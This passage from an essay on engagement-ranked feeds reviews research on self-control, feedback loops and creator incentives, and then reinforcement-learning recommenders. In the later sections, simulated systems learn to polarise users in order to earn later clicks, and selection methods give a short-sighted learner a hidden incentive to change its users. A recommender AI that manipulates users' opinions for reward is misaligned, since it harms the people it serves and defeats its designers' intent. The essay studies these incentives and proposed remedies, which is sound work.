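Hensinger and colleagues distinguish what makes people click on an article from what makes them choose an outlet. For *How relevance works for news audiences*, Schroder (2019) talked to readers, who could explain well what news did for them and gave relevance to their own lives as the main reason for their choices. A reader who goes to the BBC's site and clicks on its most sensational headline has made two choices, and a system that learns only from the click misses whatever led the reader to the site.

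### Paying to be stopped

A better test would let people choose in advance, at some cost, how much they will use an app later. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran such a test in 2020 and reported it in *Digital Addiction* (2021). They recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads and had them install Phone Dashboard, an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

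The economists were looking for both parts of their definition of addiction, habit formation and a self-control problem. Habit formation means that using an app today increases the wish to use it tomorrow. A self-control problem means that people use the app more than they would have chosen in advance.

To measure habit, the researchers offered a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of the apps over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments ended, this group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less.

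To measure self-control, the researchers let another random group set daily time limits for each app. A new limit took effect the next day, so people set it before they faced the temptation it was meant to curb. When time ran out, Phone Dashboard closed the app, and most participants could not override it immediately. Nobody received a reward for using the limits, but 78% of the group set limits that restricted their use and kept them into the final weeks. The group's average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

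Allcott and colleagues then combined these results in a mathematical model. When they left out habit formation, they estimated that self-control problems add 22 minutes of use a day, the same amount that the limits removed. But using the apps more today also makes people use them more later, and including this effect raised the estimate to 48 minutes a day, or 31% of all use of the six apps. The first 22 minutes are close to a direct measurement, while the other 26 depend on assumptions, such as how quickly habits fade.

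Participants differed widely from the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% of participants did not want to change how much they used their phones.

The participants were volunteers and not typical of American adults, though adjusting for demographic differences made the estimated effect larger. The surveys walked people through setting limits, which probably increased the effect. The experiment took place early in the pandemic, before short videos filled most feeds. It measured use of whole apps, so it can't show how much of the 48 minutes was due to ranking rather than messages from friends or boredom.

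People can overuse apps on this scale and still be better off with them. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost American users about $20 billion a year, and cite estimates that a single platform gives them benefits worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion. The two-self model shows how a user can lose from overuse and still benefit overall. At p = 5/6 in the worked example, a third of the session is unwanted and the user gains nothing overall. If each item she wanted had been worth 3 instead of 1.5, she would have had a net value of 15 despite the same overrun.

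### One more episode

More recently, in *Just One More Clip*, Bao (2025) studied viewers of an American series of 80 one-minute episodes on a phone app. Viewers bought tokens to pay for episodes, and large packages were much cheaper per episode. Bao inferred how much viewers meant to watch from the packages they chose. On average, paying viewers intended to watch for 28 minutes and watched for 51. About 39% paid more than they needed to because they kept buying small packages.

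Bao's finding supports the same idea as *Digital Addiction* without surveys or recruited volunteers, though it is not a replication because Bao did not assign anyone to a treatment. Bao's explanation is that the pull of a video lasts only a few minutes, so it can cover a one-minute episode but only the start of a long film. A viewer who would turn down a long film may therefore agree to another short episode dozens of times.

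A sensible viewer might also start with a small package to find out whether the series is any good. Bao (2026) examines this possibility in *Just One More Clip*, a set of slides updating the study with data on 11,512 users. Bao calculated what would have happened if everyone who bought the smallest package at a given point had bought the next size up instead. On average, the larger package would have saved money only between episodes 40 and 70. It would have cost viewers more in the earlier episodes, when most of these purchases were made. Caution can therefore explain many of the early purchases, but it is a poor explanation for why someone would still buy the smallest package halfway through the series.

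The welfare estimates are less secure, because whether the average viewer gained or lost seems to depend on how the model is built. In 2025 Bao estimated that the average viewer gained a net 33 cents from the series. Under the updated model, which allows for learning, the estimate is a net loss of 25 cents.

### Are clicks more honest than answers?

A defender of engagement ranking can reply that people show what they want more honestly through clicks than through survey answers. People like to think of themselves as readers of foreign news, so they tell researchers they want more of it and then watch something else. Answering a survey question commits them to nothing, while watching a clip takes up their time. On this view, people's answers differ from their behavior because of vanity, and a company that ranked by survey answers would build a feed that people praise but don't use.

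The objection is strong against evidence that consists only of self-reports. Burr and colleagues cite figures from Moment, a phone-use tracking app, showing that 64% of users regretted the time they spent on Facebook. Regret is easy to report, and people who install a tracker are probably more worried about their phone use than most. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) cites a finding by Reinecke and Hofmann that more than half of social media sessions conflict with some other important goal. But a session can conflict with a goal and still be worth it, as when somebody puts off the washing-up to talk to a friend. Audits that compare feeds with users' stated preferences have the same problem.

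The objection is weaker against *Digital Addiction*, because setting a limit is also behaviour. The participants gave up money for the feature and let it lock them out of their apps for weeks. If choices are evidence of what people want, these choices count too, and they conflict with the scrolling. Bao's viewers likewise bought a few episodes and then bought more. In both studies the conflict is between two choices that the same person made at different times, so it doesn't depend on anyone's answers to questions.

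Some participants might still have set limits they didn't want. Earlier research by Carrera and colleagues found that people sometimes accept commitments to please the experimenter or because they misunderstand the offer. Allcott and colleagues answer that their participants renewed the choice repeatedly over 12 weeks, and that those who used limits more also showed other signs of a self-control problem. A different method, based on how much people valued the payments for cutting down, produced an even larger estimate. This evidence makes it unlikely that politeness explains the whole effect.

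The evidence covers only total time. A 30-minute limit on Instagram shows that someone wants to use it less, but not which posts she would drop, and a ranking system has to decide post by post. To find that out, researchers mostly have to ask people, who may give answers that make them look good.

Even deliberate choices can be misleading about what people want. The 2026 brief describes work by Bursztyn and colleagues on people who would prefer that a platform did not exist but use it because everyone else does. They open the app deliberately, but this shows only that they would rather not be left out.

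### Which self should count

Even if people do have two sets of preferences, the reflective ones are not necessarily the true ones. Kleinberg and colleagues treat them as the person's "actual" preferences, and present this as a perspective they have chosen. Defining relevance as what users would endorse on reflection involves the same choice, as does basing a ranking method on a two-self model. A critic can call this paternalism, since it means telling people that what they enjoy is not what they want. Reflective preferences can also come from snobbery or from guilt about harmless pleasures. Burr and colleagues raise the deeper doubt that people may have no settled goal to discover and may form their preferences only when they face a choice. They also ask whether steering users towards a healthier diet of news would be coercive.

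One reply to the charge of paternalism is that users set the standard themselves. Paternalism means overriding someone's judgement for their own good, whereas a person who sets a time limit is acting on her own. *SwitchTube* (2026) describes time limits and similar tools as a way for the present self to bind the future self, and notes that designers have produced hundreds of them. Burr and colleagues take a related idea from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, that people act autonomously when their desires agree with what they want to desire. A man who scrolls while wishing he didn't want to is less autonomous in this sense than one who scrolls contentedly, although their usage logs would look alike.

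Ranking by engagement is also a choice between a user's two selves. A feed trained on clicks gives most weight to whichever self does the clicking, and nobody asked users whether they wanted that. A company can't avoid this choice by doing nothing, just as it can't avoid putting the items in some order.

Both replies justify giving people tools and following the wishes they express, but not a company or government guessing at the wishes of people who have expressed none. Default limits, which the 2026 brief discusses as a policy option, are an intermediate case because users can change them but did not ask for them. Teenagers are another difficult case, since the brief suggests that they may not yet have formed a view of how much social media is good for them.

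Helping people act on their reflective preferences also did less for their happiness than one might expect. In *Digital Addiction*, paying people to cut down improved an overall index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, a small gain that came mostly from better concentration. The time limits had a smaller effect that could have been chance. Neither intervention clearly changed happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. The experiment was short, and people can have good reasons unrelated to mood for wanting their time back. But the results give little support for overriding people's impulses to make them happier.

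A short delay is one way to avoid choosing between a person's earlier decision to set a limit and their later wish to exceed it. Some participants in *Digital Addiction* could extend a limit after waiting two, five or twenty minutes. If the temptation fades quickly, someone who still wants to continue after the wait is probably not acting on impulse.

The 2026 brief proposes a similar test for design features. A feature is addictive if people choosing in advance would prefer not to have it, and merely engaging if they would be happy to keep it. This works for autoplay, which people can judge before they open an app, but less well for individual items, because nobody can decide in advance about a story they have not heard of. When the commuter planned to read a summary, she did not know that a politician had walked out of an interview. If she had known, she might have planned to watch the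 interview.

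## How retraining, changing tastes and creators reinforce the loop

When the commuter watched three clips and left the summary unopened, the news app gained three records in favour of clips and none in favour of summaries. Most platforms regularly retrain their recommender systems on the latest records of behaviour. A slight lean towards clips can then grow in three ways, each of which can happen without the others. The app may stop collecting evidence about items it no longer shows, the commuter may come to like what she keeps seeing, and publishers may notice what does well and make more of it.

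### Items that never get a second chance

A system can record responses only to items it has shown. Suppose the news app introduces a daily summary and a daily quiz. Readers would open the summary 30% of the time and the quiz 25% of the time, but the app has no data yet, so it shows each ten times. By chance, readers open the summary once and the quiz three times, so the app estimates the rates at 10% and 30%.

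If the app always shows the item with the higher estimate, the quiz's estimate will almost certainly settle near 25%, well above the summary's 10%. The summary then never appears again, so its estimate stays wrong however much data the app collects about the quiz. Such a low estimate is not unusual, since an item with a true rate of 30% gets at most one click in ten showings about 15% of the time. The bandit that chose thumbnails guarded against this by picking at random for one view in ten.

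Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated the same problem on a larger scale. They created 100 users with fixed tastes and added ten new items at every step. At each step, every user chose one item they had not chosen before, based on how much they expected to value it and its position in the ranking. An item in tenth place had to look about six times as valuable as the item in first place to be chosen over it.

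The researchers compared four standard methods, which ranked items by popularity, by how well their attributes matched the user's profile, by the choices of the user's social contacts, and by tastes inferred from patterns in all users' choices. They also ran a random ranking and an ideal one based on each user's true values. To measure the effect of retraining, they trained each method once, after 50 steps, then reran the simulation with training at every step from the tenth onwards.

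They paired each user with the most similar other user and measured the overlap in what the two had consumed. When the methods trained only once, the pairs became slightly more alike than under ideal recommendations, then returned to the ideal level. When the methods retrained at every step, all four made the pairs more alike than the ideal ranking did, and the gap kept growing, but users got no more value from their choices. The users who got the least value had generally converged the most with their partners.

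The simulated users' tastes never changed, so the narrowing came entirely from the data. They also never clicked on impulse or on anything they would regret. The result therefore shows that retraining can entrench an early pattern, but not that the pattern will favour compelling items. The pattern would favour them if the early clicks were impulsive, as the commuter's may have been.

This part of the loop may be fairly easy to correct, because it is a statistical error. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues weighted the records to correct for the system's influence on them, and found that this could both make users' behaviour less uniform and give users more value.

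### Tastes that grow with exposure

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) also models changes in the user's tastes. It represents her interest in an item, or in a whole category such as cookery videos, by a number μ, which is positive if she is interested and negative if she isn't. In the paper's simulation, she clicks with probability 1/(1 + e^−μ), which is 50% when μ is 0, 73% when it is 1 and 27% when it is −1.

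Each time the system shows the item, her interest rises by a small step δ if she clicks and falls by δ if she doesn't. On average, then:

change in μ per showing = δ × (probability of a click − probability of no click)

If δ is 0.01, an interest of 1 grows by about 0.005 per showing, and an interest of −1 falls by the same amount. An interest of 0 doesn't change on average, but a few chance clicks are enough to make it tend to grow. This is a positive feedback loop, because interest makes clicks more likely and clicks increase interest.

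Jiang and colleagues call an interest degenerate if it moves without limit from where it started, which can mean obsession or loathing. A weakly degenerate interest eventually passes any given limit but may come back, while a strongly degenerate one eventually stays beyond it. They prove that if the system keeps showing the item for ever, it is essentially enough for weak degeneracy that an interest above some threshold always has some chance of rising further, and an interest below it some chance of falling further. Strong degeneracy also requires that the size of each step is limited and that the average push away from the middle doesn't fade.

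They then simulated one user and 100 items for 5,000 steps, showing five items at each step, and compared five ways of choosing which items to show. The table lists these methods by how fast the user's interests drifted, starting with the fastest.

| Algorithm | Items it shows |
|---|---|
| Optimal oracle | Those for which a click raises interest the most |
| Oracle | Those with the highest current interest, which it has exactly |
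| Thompson sampling | Those that score highest when it draws a plausible click rate for each at random |
| Upper confidence bound | Those never shown, then those with the best click rate plus a bonus for few showings |
| Random | Any five |

With every algorithm except the random one, the feed and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the same five items, the ones that clicks reinforced most. The optimal oracle also collected the most clicks in the long run, so a system that optimizes for long-term clicks is rewarded for behaving like it.

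### How accuracy and exploration can speed the drift

In this simulation, a more accurate model of the user protected her less, even though it made fewer mistakes about what she liked. An accurate model shows items that she is likely to click on, each click raises her interest, and the higher interest makes the next click more likely. A poor model often shows items she ignores, so it reinforces her favourites more slowly.

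The paper also analyses a simpler rule, which makes the role of exploration easier to follow. If each showing multiplies interest by (1 + k), then after t showings:

μ(t) = μ(0) × (1 + k)^t

Suppose a user's interest in item A starts at 1 and grows by 1% per showing (k = 0.01), while their interest in item B starts at 0.3 and grows by 5% per showing (k = 0.05). The system shows both items every round.

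| Round | Interest in A | Interest in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 1.22 | 0.80 |
| 31 | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| 50 | 1.64 | 3.44 |
| 100 | 2.70 | 39.45 |

B overtakes A after about 31 rounds. From then on, the item that changes her fastest ranks first in a system that sorts by current interest, although nobody programmed the system to look for such items.

If there is room for only one item, a system that always picks the item with higher interest will keep showing A, and B will stay at 0.3. If the system explores by alternating between the two, B catches up after about 62 rounds. The system can then show only B, and interest in the item shown grows by 5% a round instead of 1%. Here exploration has sped up the drift, because it revealed the item with the faster growth. But a little exploration might make no difference. If B is shown one round in ten, it gains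 5% in that round while A gains about 9% over the other nine, so B never catches up.

Jiang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they added random errors to the oracle's rankings. Small errors made the user's interests drift faster than no errors did, because some items that rose by chance reinforced those interests more quickly. Larger errors slowed the drift again. Even the random algorithm did not stop the drift, since each time an item is shown, the user's interest in it rises or falls.

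Item B need not be bad for her. It could be chess, which many people find dull until they have seen a few games, and most of us acquired our hobbies in a similar way. The model has no variable for whether she would endorse the new taste, so it describes preference shift in general, not harm specifically.

It also assumes that exposure shapes taste. The Tech Policy Press essay on feedback loops reviews the evidence that what people engage with affects what a system shows them, that what they see affects what they think, and that what they think affects what they engage with. It concludes that all three links probably exist in some form, but that the effects tend to be small and depend on context. Only the first link, from engagement to recommendations, is part of the software. Luo and colleagues have since found signs of self-reinforcement on a live platform.

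### Creators who copy what works

In January 2018 Facebook changed what its News Feed rewarded. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that product teams would shift their focus from "helping you find relevant content" to "more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a *Wall Street Journal* report based on internal company documents, describes the points system Facebook then used to measure success. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned 30. The points also depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

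That autumn Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook to complain that the most divisive material was spreading furthest. He cited a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. At 30 points each, those comments would have been worth as much as 480,000 likes. BuzzFeed struggled to get attention for its posts about animals and self-care, and Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

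Political parties told Facebook much the same. In an internal report from April 2019, company researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but in the end "you use what works".

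These statements come from interested parties. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018, and a party that has turned negative may want to blame an algorithm. *The Washington Post*, in an article republished by Stars and Stripes (2021), checked the Polish story against public data. Dominik Batorski, the founder of a social media analytics firm, found that negative posts seemed to get more attention after 2018. But one of the two main parties, Civic Platform, had already turned negative in 2015, when it lost elections, and the other, Law and Justice, became more positive on its main page after 2018. Batorski examined only the official pages, and the report did not name the party that described the shift, so the data neither confirm nor refute that party's estimate.

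Facebook responded that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, which had been growing for decades. This fairly answers the charge that Facebook divided society, but it doesn't address the narrower claim that publishers and parties changed what they posted.

Better evidence for that claim comes from American newspapers, which often give a story different headlines in print and online. Shen (2025), in *Platforms as Editors*, matched the two versions at eleven papers and scored their political slant by how often Democrats or Republicans in Congress used the same phrases. On 19 July 2022, Facebook announced that it had changed its algorithm to show less political content. Each extra point of slant in a print headline was associated with an additional gap of 0.71 points between the online and print versions in the three weeks before the announcement, and 0.41 points in the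 three weeks after. The papers posted as often as before, and the emotional tone of the headlines did not change.

Readers' tastes are an unlikely explanation, because the share of viewers who engaged with a post stayed about the same while average views fell from roughly 100,000 to 73,000. The measure of slant is crude. It rates a *New York Times* headline about a Republican plan to "Repeal the Affordable Care Act" as strongly left-leaning, but the print version, about "Dismantling the Care Act", as neutral. Shen also estimates that changing the algorithm could remove about 90% of the slant that newspapers add online. This estimate is less certain than the change in the headlines, because it depends on a detailed model of how readers, newspapers and Facebook behave.

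The same process can improve what people see. In 2013 and 2014 Facebook changed its feed to favour high-quality news. Garz and Szucs (2023), in *Algorithmic selection and supply of political news on Facebook*, compared German newspapers' Facebook posts with their print editions and found that the papers responded by posting about 30% more news on substantive political issues. Creators adapt to whatever a platform rewards, which amplifies the effects of that reward, whether good or bad.

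Engagement rewards both quality and tricks such as clickbait. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) models creators who compete for engagement and can invest in both. In the model, the two tend to appear in the same posts, and the same pattern appears in data from Twitter. A platform therefore can't assume that a post with a manipulative headline is worthless. But the tricks can leave users worse off than random recommendations would.

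Creators can reinforce the loop even if a company stops retraining its recommender system, because they would still study which posts succeed. *CHASE* (2026) simulated creators who repeatedly revised their documents to rank higher under an AI ranker that never changed. Over 20 rounds in six subject areas, the features that the ranking favoured became less closely aligned with independent judges' assessments of quality, though the pattern varied a good deal between subjects.

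### Product tests as a slower loop

The people who build a feed also respond to engagement. When a team wants to change the ranking, layout or notifications, it usually gives the new version to a random group of users and compares that group with everyone else. An engineer who worked on ranking at Instagram wrote on the site Future that teams may run thousands of these experiments at once.

If a team keeps the changes that raise engagement and drops the rest, it acts like a bandit algorithm whose options are product designs. Like the platform in the two-self model, it would keep changes that appeal to users' impulses along with changes that serve them. It would also learn which kinds of changes tend to raise engagement, and propose more of them. The gains compound, so 20 changes that each lengthen sessions by 1% would together lengthen them by about 22%. This can happen even if no single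 change looks objectionable and nobody intends the result.

Each cycle of this loop takes weeks, compared with seconds for a bandit, but the loop can change things that are fixed for the bandit, including the reward. At Facebook, tests in August 2018 found that the new ranking had slowed the decline in comments and mostly improved the number of people using the site each day, although they spent less time there. The company kept the change, even though surveys that summer had found that many users thought their feeds had got worse.

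In April 2020 Facebook staff proposed removing a boost for posts likely to be reshared in long chains, which early tests on civic and health content had linked to the spread of falsehoods. According to an internal memo that Hagey and Horwitz quote, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea more widely but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff" with the measure of meaningful interactions, a condition that protects whatever the measure already favours.

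Not every team selects changes by engagement alone. The Instagram engineer's criterion was whether a change was "net good" for everyone on the platform. But a team has to turn such a criterion into numbers, and engagement is the easiest number to move during a test. Companies also reward product teams for short-term gains in usage, according to the Social Science Research Council's summary of *Better Feeds* (2025), a report by an expert group convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute.

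Ordinary tests also tend to miss how creators respond to a new ranking. BuzzFeed wrote its posts for Facebook as a whole, so any change in what it wrote would have reached users with the old ranking as well as users with the new one. Comparing the two groups would mostly have hidden the effect of that change.

### What holds the loops back

*Degenerate Feedback Loops* models a user who always returns, looks at five more items and never tires of the feed itself, whereas real people get bored or have enough and leave. Its user can still tire of particular items. The simulation drew each item's δ at random between −0.01 and 0.01, so for about half of the items a click slightly lowered her interest, which then drifts back towards indifference. The feed narrowed anyway, because the algorithms moved on to the items that clicks reinforced. The model also assumes how fast interests change. With steps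 no larger than 0.01, raising the chance of a click from 50% to 88% takes at least 200 more clicks than refusals.

Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021), in *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*, added two kinds of disturbance to the same model. Random fluctuations in interest, like changes of mood, slowed the loop but did not stop it. Occasional resets did limit it. A reset happens when somebody has satisfied an interest, forgotten it or found a new one. If a reset wipes out the interest completely and has probability q at each step, the expected interest in an item that the system keeps showing stays below:

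average δ × (1/q − 1)

With their average δ of 0.005, a reset every 100 steps gives a ceiling of about 0.5, at which the user would click 62% of the time. A reset every 1,000 steps raises the ceiling to about 5, at which she would click more than 99% of the time. Whether boredom protects people therefore depends on how often it sets in, which the researchers left to be estimated from real behaviour.

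Users can leave, which is a stronger check. In an internal training video about the 2018 change, a Facebook employee said that people would probably leave the app if it was bad for them. The 2019 report compared outrage to fast food, whose short-term value was "not worth the long-term cost". The company did respond, but slowly. According to Stars and Stripes, an angry emoji first counted for five points, and by October 2020 it counted for nothing. But people who leave also stop producing data, so the next round of training relies more heavily on those who stayed, who are likely to be the people the feed suits or those who find it hardest to put down.

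In theory, a growing supply of new items can prevent the drift altogether. A system with a fixed stock has to show some items repeatedly, but if the stock grows at least in proportion to time, the system can limit how often it shows each item. Jiang and colleagues tested this over 10,000 steps, starting from 100 items. Slow growth, to 600 items, was enough to stop runaway interests under the random algorithm and, apart from a slight upward drift, under upper confidence bound. Thompson sampling needed growth to about 50,000 items. Both oracles produced runaway interests at every rate of growth because they did not explore new items.

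News sites and video platforms add items much faster than anyone can view them, which is a good reason to doubt that real feeds behave like the fixed-stock model. But new items don't prevent every kind of narrowing. The simulation by Chaney and colleagues added ten items at every step, and its users still became too much alike. New items also need to differ from the old ones to prevent narrowing, because a user's growing interest may be in a whole category. If several outlets respond to the commuter's clicks by cutting their own clips of politicians walking out of interviews, the app will have more items every morning but will still show her the same kind of clip.

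## When changing the user pays: training for long-run engagement

In most of the models of changing taste described so far, the system optimized for the next click, and the user's interests changed as a by-product. Once a system also optimizes for next week's clicks, changing those interests can become one of the ways it increases its reward.

### Counting future rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to choose the actions that earn the most reward over a series of steps. The bandit algorithm that picked a thumbnail is the simplest case, because it treats every choice as separate. Fuller versions account for how each choice changes the situation in which the system makes the next one.

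The horizon is how far into the future a system counts reward. Designers usually set it with a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. Xue, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *PrefRec*, apply the standard formula to recommender systems:

total reward = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward from the current step, r₁ the reward from the next one, and so on. If γ is 0, only r₀ counts. If γ is 0.9, a click ten steps away counts about 35% as much as a click now.

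Suppose the news app can treat the commuter in one of two ways. It can satisfy her present tastes, which earns 0.5 clicks per step for as long as she uses it. Or it can show her political feuds, which she doesn't much care for. These earn only 0.3 clicks per step for five steps, but by then she has acquired the taste, and they earn 0.8 from then on. The totals are:

satisfying = 0.5 / (1 − γ)

shifting = (0.3 + 0.5γ⁵) / (1 − γ)

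Shifting earns more when γ⁵ is above 0.4, which means when γ is above about 0.83.

| Discount factor γ | Satisfying present tastes | Shifting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 0.8 | 2.50 | 2.32 |
| 0.9 | 5.00 | 5.95 |
| 0.95 | 10.00 | 13.74 |

This can happen without anyone at the company intending it. The training procedure estimates how much reward tends to follow each choice. If people who saw several feuds in a row later clicked more, the estimate for showing feuds rises.

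Companies still have good reasons to want a long horizon. Suppose a third option, misleading headlines, earns 0.9 clicks per step, but after each step there is a 20% chance that the commuter deletes the app. Its total is 0.9 / (1 − 0.8γ), which beats satisfying her tastes only when γ is below 0.8. With γ at 0.7, misleading her is the best of the three options. Raising γ to 0.9 lengthens the horizon and makes misleading her the worst option, but it also makes shifting her tastes the best.

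### How a short-sighted system acquires a longer view

An obvious precaution is to set γ to 0, which should remove any reward for changing users. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that this can fail. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. A recommender that has to predict clicks can improve its score by predicting better, but its score also improves if its users become easier to predict, either because their interests change or because the less predictable ones leave.

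The researchers first tested learners on a very simple game played against their own past choices. At each step, the learner either cooperates or defects. Defecting gains half a point now but loses a whole point at the next step, so constant cooperation averages 0 and constant defection averages −0.5. A learner with γ set to 0 should ignore the later loss and defect, and learners trained in the ordinary way almost always did.

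Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a method that runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Learners that happened to cooperate were benefiting from their own earlier cooperation by the time they were compared, so they scored well and were copied. With large populations, the learners often ended up cooperating, even though each was still trained only on its immediate reward.

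A second route, which needs no population, is Q-learning, a common method that keeps a running estimate of each action's value. In three of five runs with γ at 0, a Q-learner settled into cooperating 80–90% of the time. A learner that mostly repeats its last action usually cooperates just after cooperating, for a score of 0, and usually defects just after defecting, for a score of −0.5. Its records therefore make cooperation look about as good as defection, although defecting would have scored higher at every step.

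The team also simulated a news recommender. At each step a user arrives and the system chooses which type of article to put first. The user's interest in that type then rises, and people who like what they see come back more often. Twenty recommenders trained with population-based selection became accurate sooner than those trained without it. They also changed users' interests faster and further, and changed the mix of users faster. Among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those trained with selection caused more change at the same level of accuracy. The experiment shows that a change in the training set-up can increase this drift in users while the reward stays the same. It isn't evidence that news readers behave this way, because the researchers wrote the drift into the simulation.

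Companies' product tests resemble this kind of selection. A team might train several rankers to predict only the next click, try each on a separate group of users for a month, and keep the one with the most engagement. If one ranker happened to give its group a taste for easily predicted content, that taste would increase its engagement before the month ended. A long test can therefore reintroduce a long horizon that the engineers deliberately left out of training.

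Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that any later rewards from one learner's actions went to the next learner. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

### Polarise first, satisfy later

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a system that counts future reward. They define "user tampering" as a recommender changing a user's opinions as part of earning more engagement later. Tampering is learnable if changing the user would raise the system's expected reward. A system exploits tampering if, in at least one situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if its recommendations didn't affect people's preferences.

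Their simulated recommender shows a user 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. Users' chances of clicking depend on the source. A "strong left" user, for example, starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the other two. The simulation also includes a backlash effect: seeing posts from the opposing side raises a user's chance of clicking on posts from their own, up to 75%. The researchers based this on work by the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

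A Q-learning system trained on five such users developed a three-phase strategy. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter of the session showing centrist and left-wing posts, and their responses showed which kind of user they were. In the second quarter, it mainly showed them right-wing posts, which they seldom clicked on but which pushed them further left. In the second half, it mainly showed left-wing posts and got the extra clicks. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed centrists, whom the backlash effect did not affect, what they already liked. The same phases appeared with four kinds of user that were not in the training set.

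For comparison, Kasirzadeh and Evans ran a crude alternative that recommended at random for ten posts and then stuck to whichever source had done best. It earned a similar total reward. They find this worrying because retraining kept producing the polarising strategy even though a much less manipulative one earned nearly as much. But the result also suggests that, in this setting, a platform would lose little reward by ruling out the polarising strategy.

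The simulation is small, and its outcome depends on the backlash effect. If seeing opposing posts didn't change people's views, the system would have nothing to exploit. Kasirzadeh and Evans call their environment highly abstracted and say it shows what such a system can learn, not how the behaviour would appear on a real platform. They also used basic Q-learning, which is certain to find the best strategy eventually, while industrial systems use approximations that might miss it.

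An operator could also train a recommender to change users on purpose. In the master's thesis *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) gave simulated recommenders rewards designed to encourage political polarisation or its opposite. Sparr presents this as a possible future use and says the thesis does not prove that it is happening now, or even that it is feasible with current systems.

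### When an incentive to change the user exists

Simulations show what one system learned under one set of assumptions. A causal influence diagram gives a more general answer. It is a drawing in which arrows run from causes to effects, with special symbols for the system's decision and its reward. A simple feed has two routes to a click:

- posts shown → click
- posts shown → user's opinions → later click

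In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) proved that an agent can have an incentive to control something only if, in a diagram of the problem, a path of arrows runs from the agent's decision, through that thing, to its reward. For a recommender rewarded for clicks, one such path runs from the posts it shows, through the user's opinions, to the clicks, so it may have an incentive to influence those opinions. For example, it might raise its click rate by showing posts that stir strong emotions, if emotional users are easier to predict.

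The second route matters only if the horizon extends past the present click. If the reward covers only that click, the diagram has no arrow from later changes in opinion to the reward. Including later clicks adds the arrow. A path shows that an incentive could exist, but not how strong it is. In the commuter's case, the path is there whenever γ is above 0, but shifting her tastes increases the total discounted reward only when γ is above 0.83.

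A recommender system can also affect users without having an incentive to do so. For example, a feed may make people gloomy as a side effect, even if their gloom changes none of the behaviour the system measures.

Everitt and colleagues propose removing the incentive to change the user by rewarding the system for the clicks a separate model predicts the original user would have made, instead of for actual clicks. Changing her opinions would then not increase the reward, because the model would still describe the person she was before. *Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that engineers usually train such a model on past behaviour. If recommendations change how people respond, those responses can enter the model's training data, and the system again has an incentive to change users. Kasirzadeh and Evans add that a frozen model goes out of date. Someone who became interested in politics independently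 would still be shown little of it.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, tested a broader version of the idea in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation. They selected recommenders by the reward each would have earned if users' interests had changed as they would under some default, such as random recommendations. Recommenders could still earn reward by building loyalty through good service. Users' interests drifted more slowly than under ordinary selection, with no meaningful loss of accuracy.

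But the simulated users' tastes still drifted. Even completely random recommendations caused some drift, because users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Accurate recommendations caused more, because they repeated the same topics. Removing the incentive to change users' tastes therefore leaves other causes of drift in place, including the cycle of exposure and clicks, which can happen without any planning by the system.

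It is also unclear whether a system should avoid every change. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) point out that users welcome some changes in their tastes. One of them, for example, dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't. They argue that distinguishing welcome changes from unwelcome ones requires knowing people's preferences about their own preferences, which causal analysis cannot supply. They make the same objection to a method by Carroll and colleagues that penalises a recommender for "unnatural" shifts in preferences. The objection is persuasive, but as Ashton and Franklin acknowledge, a system that learned which tastes people wish they had could also try to change those wishes.

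### Recommenders trained for return visits

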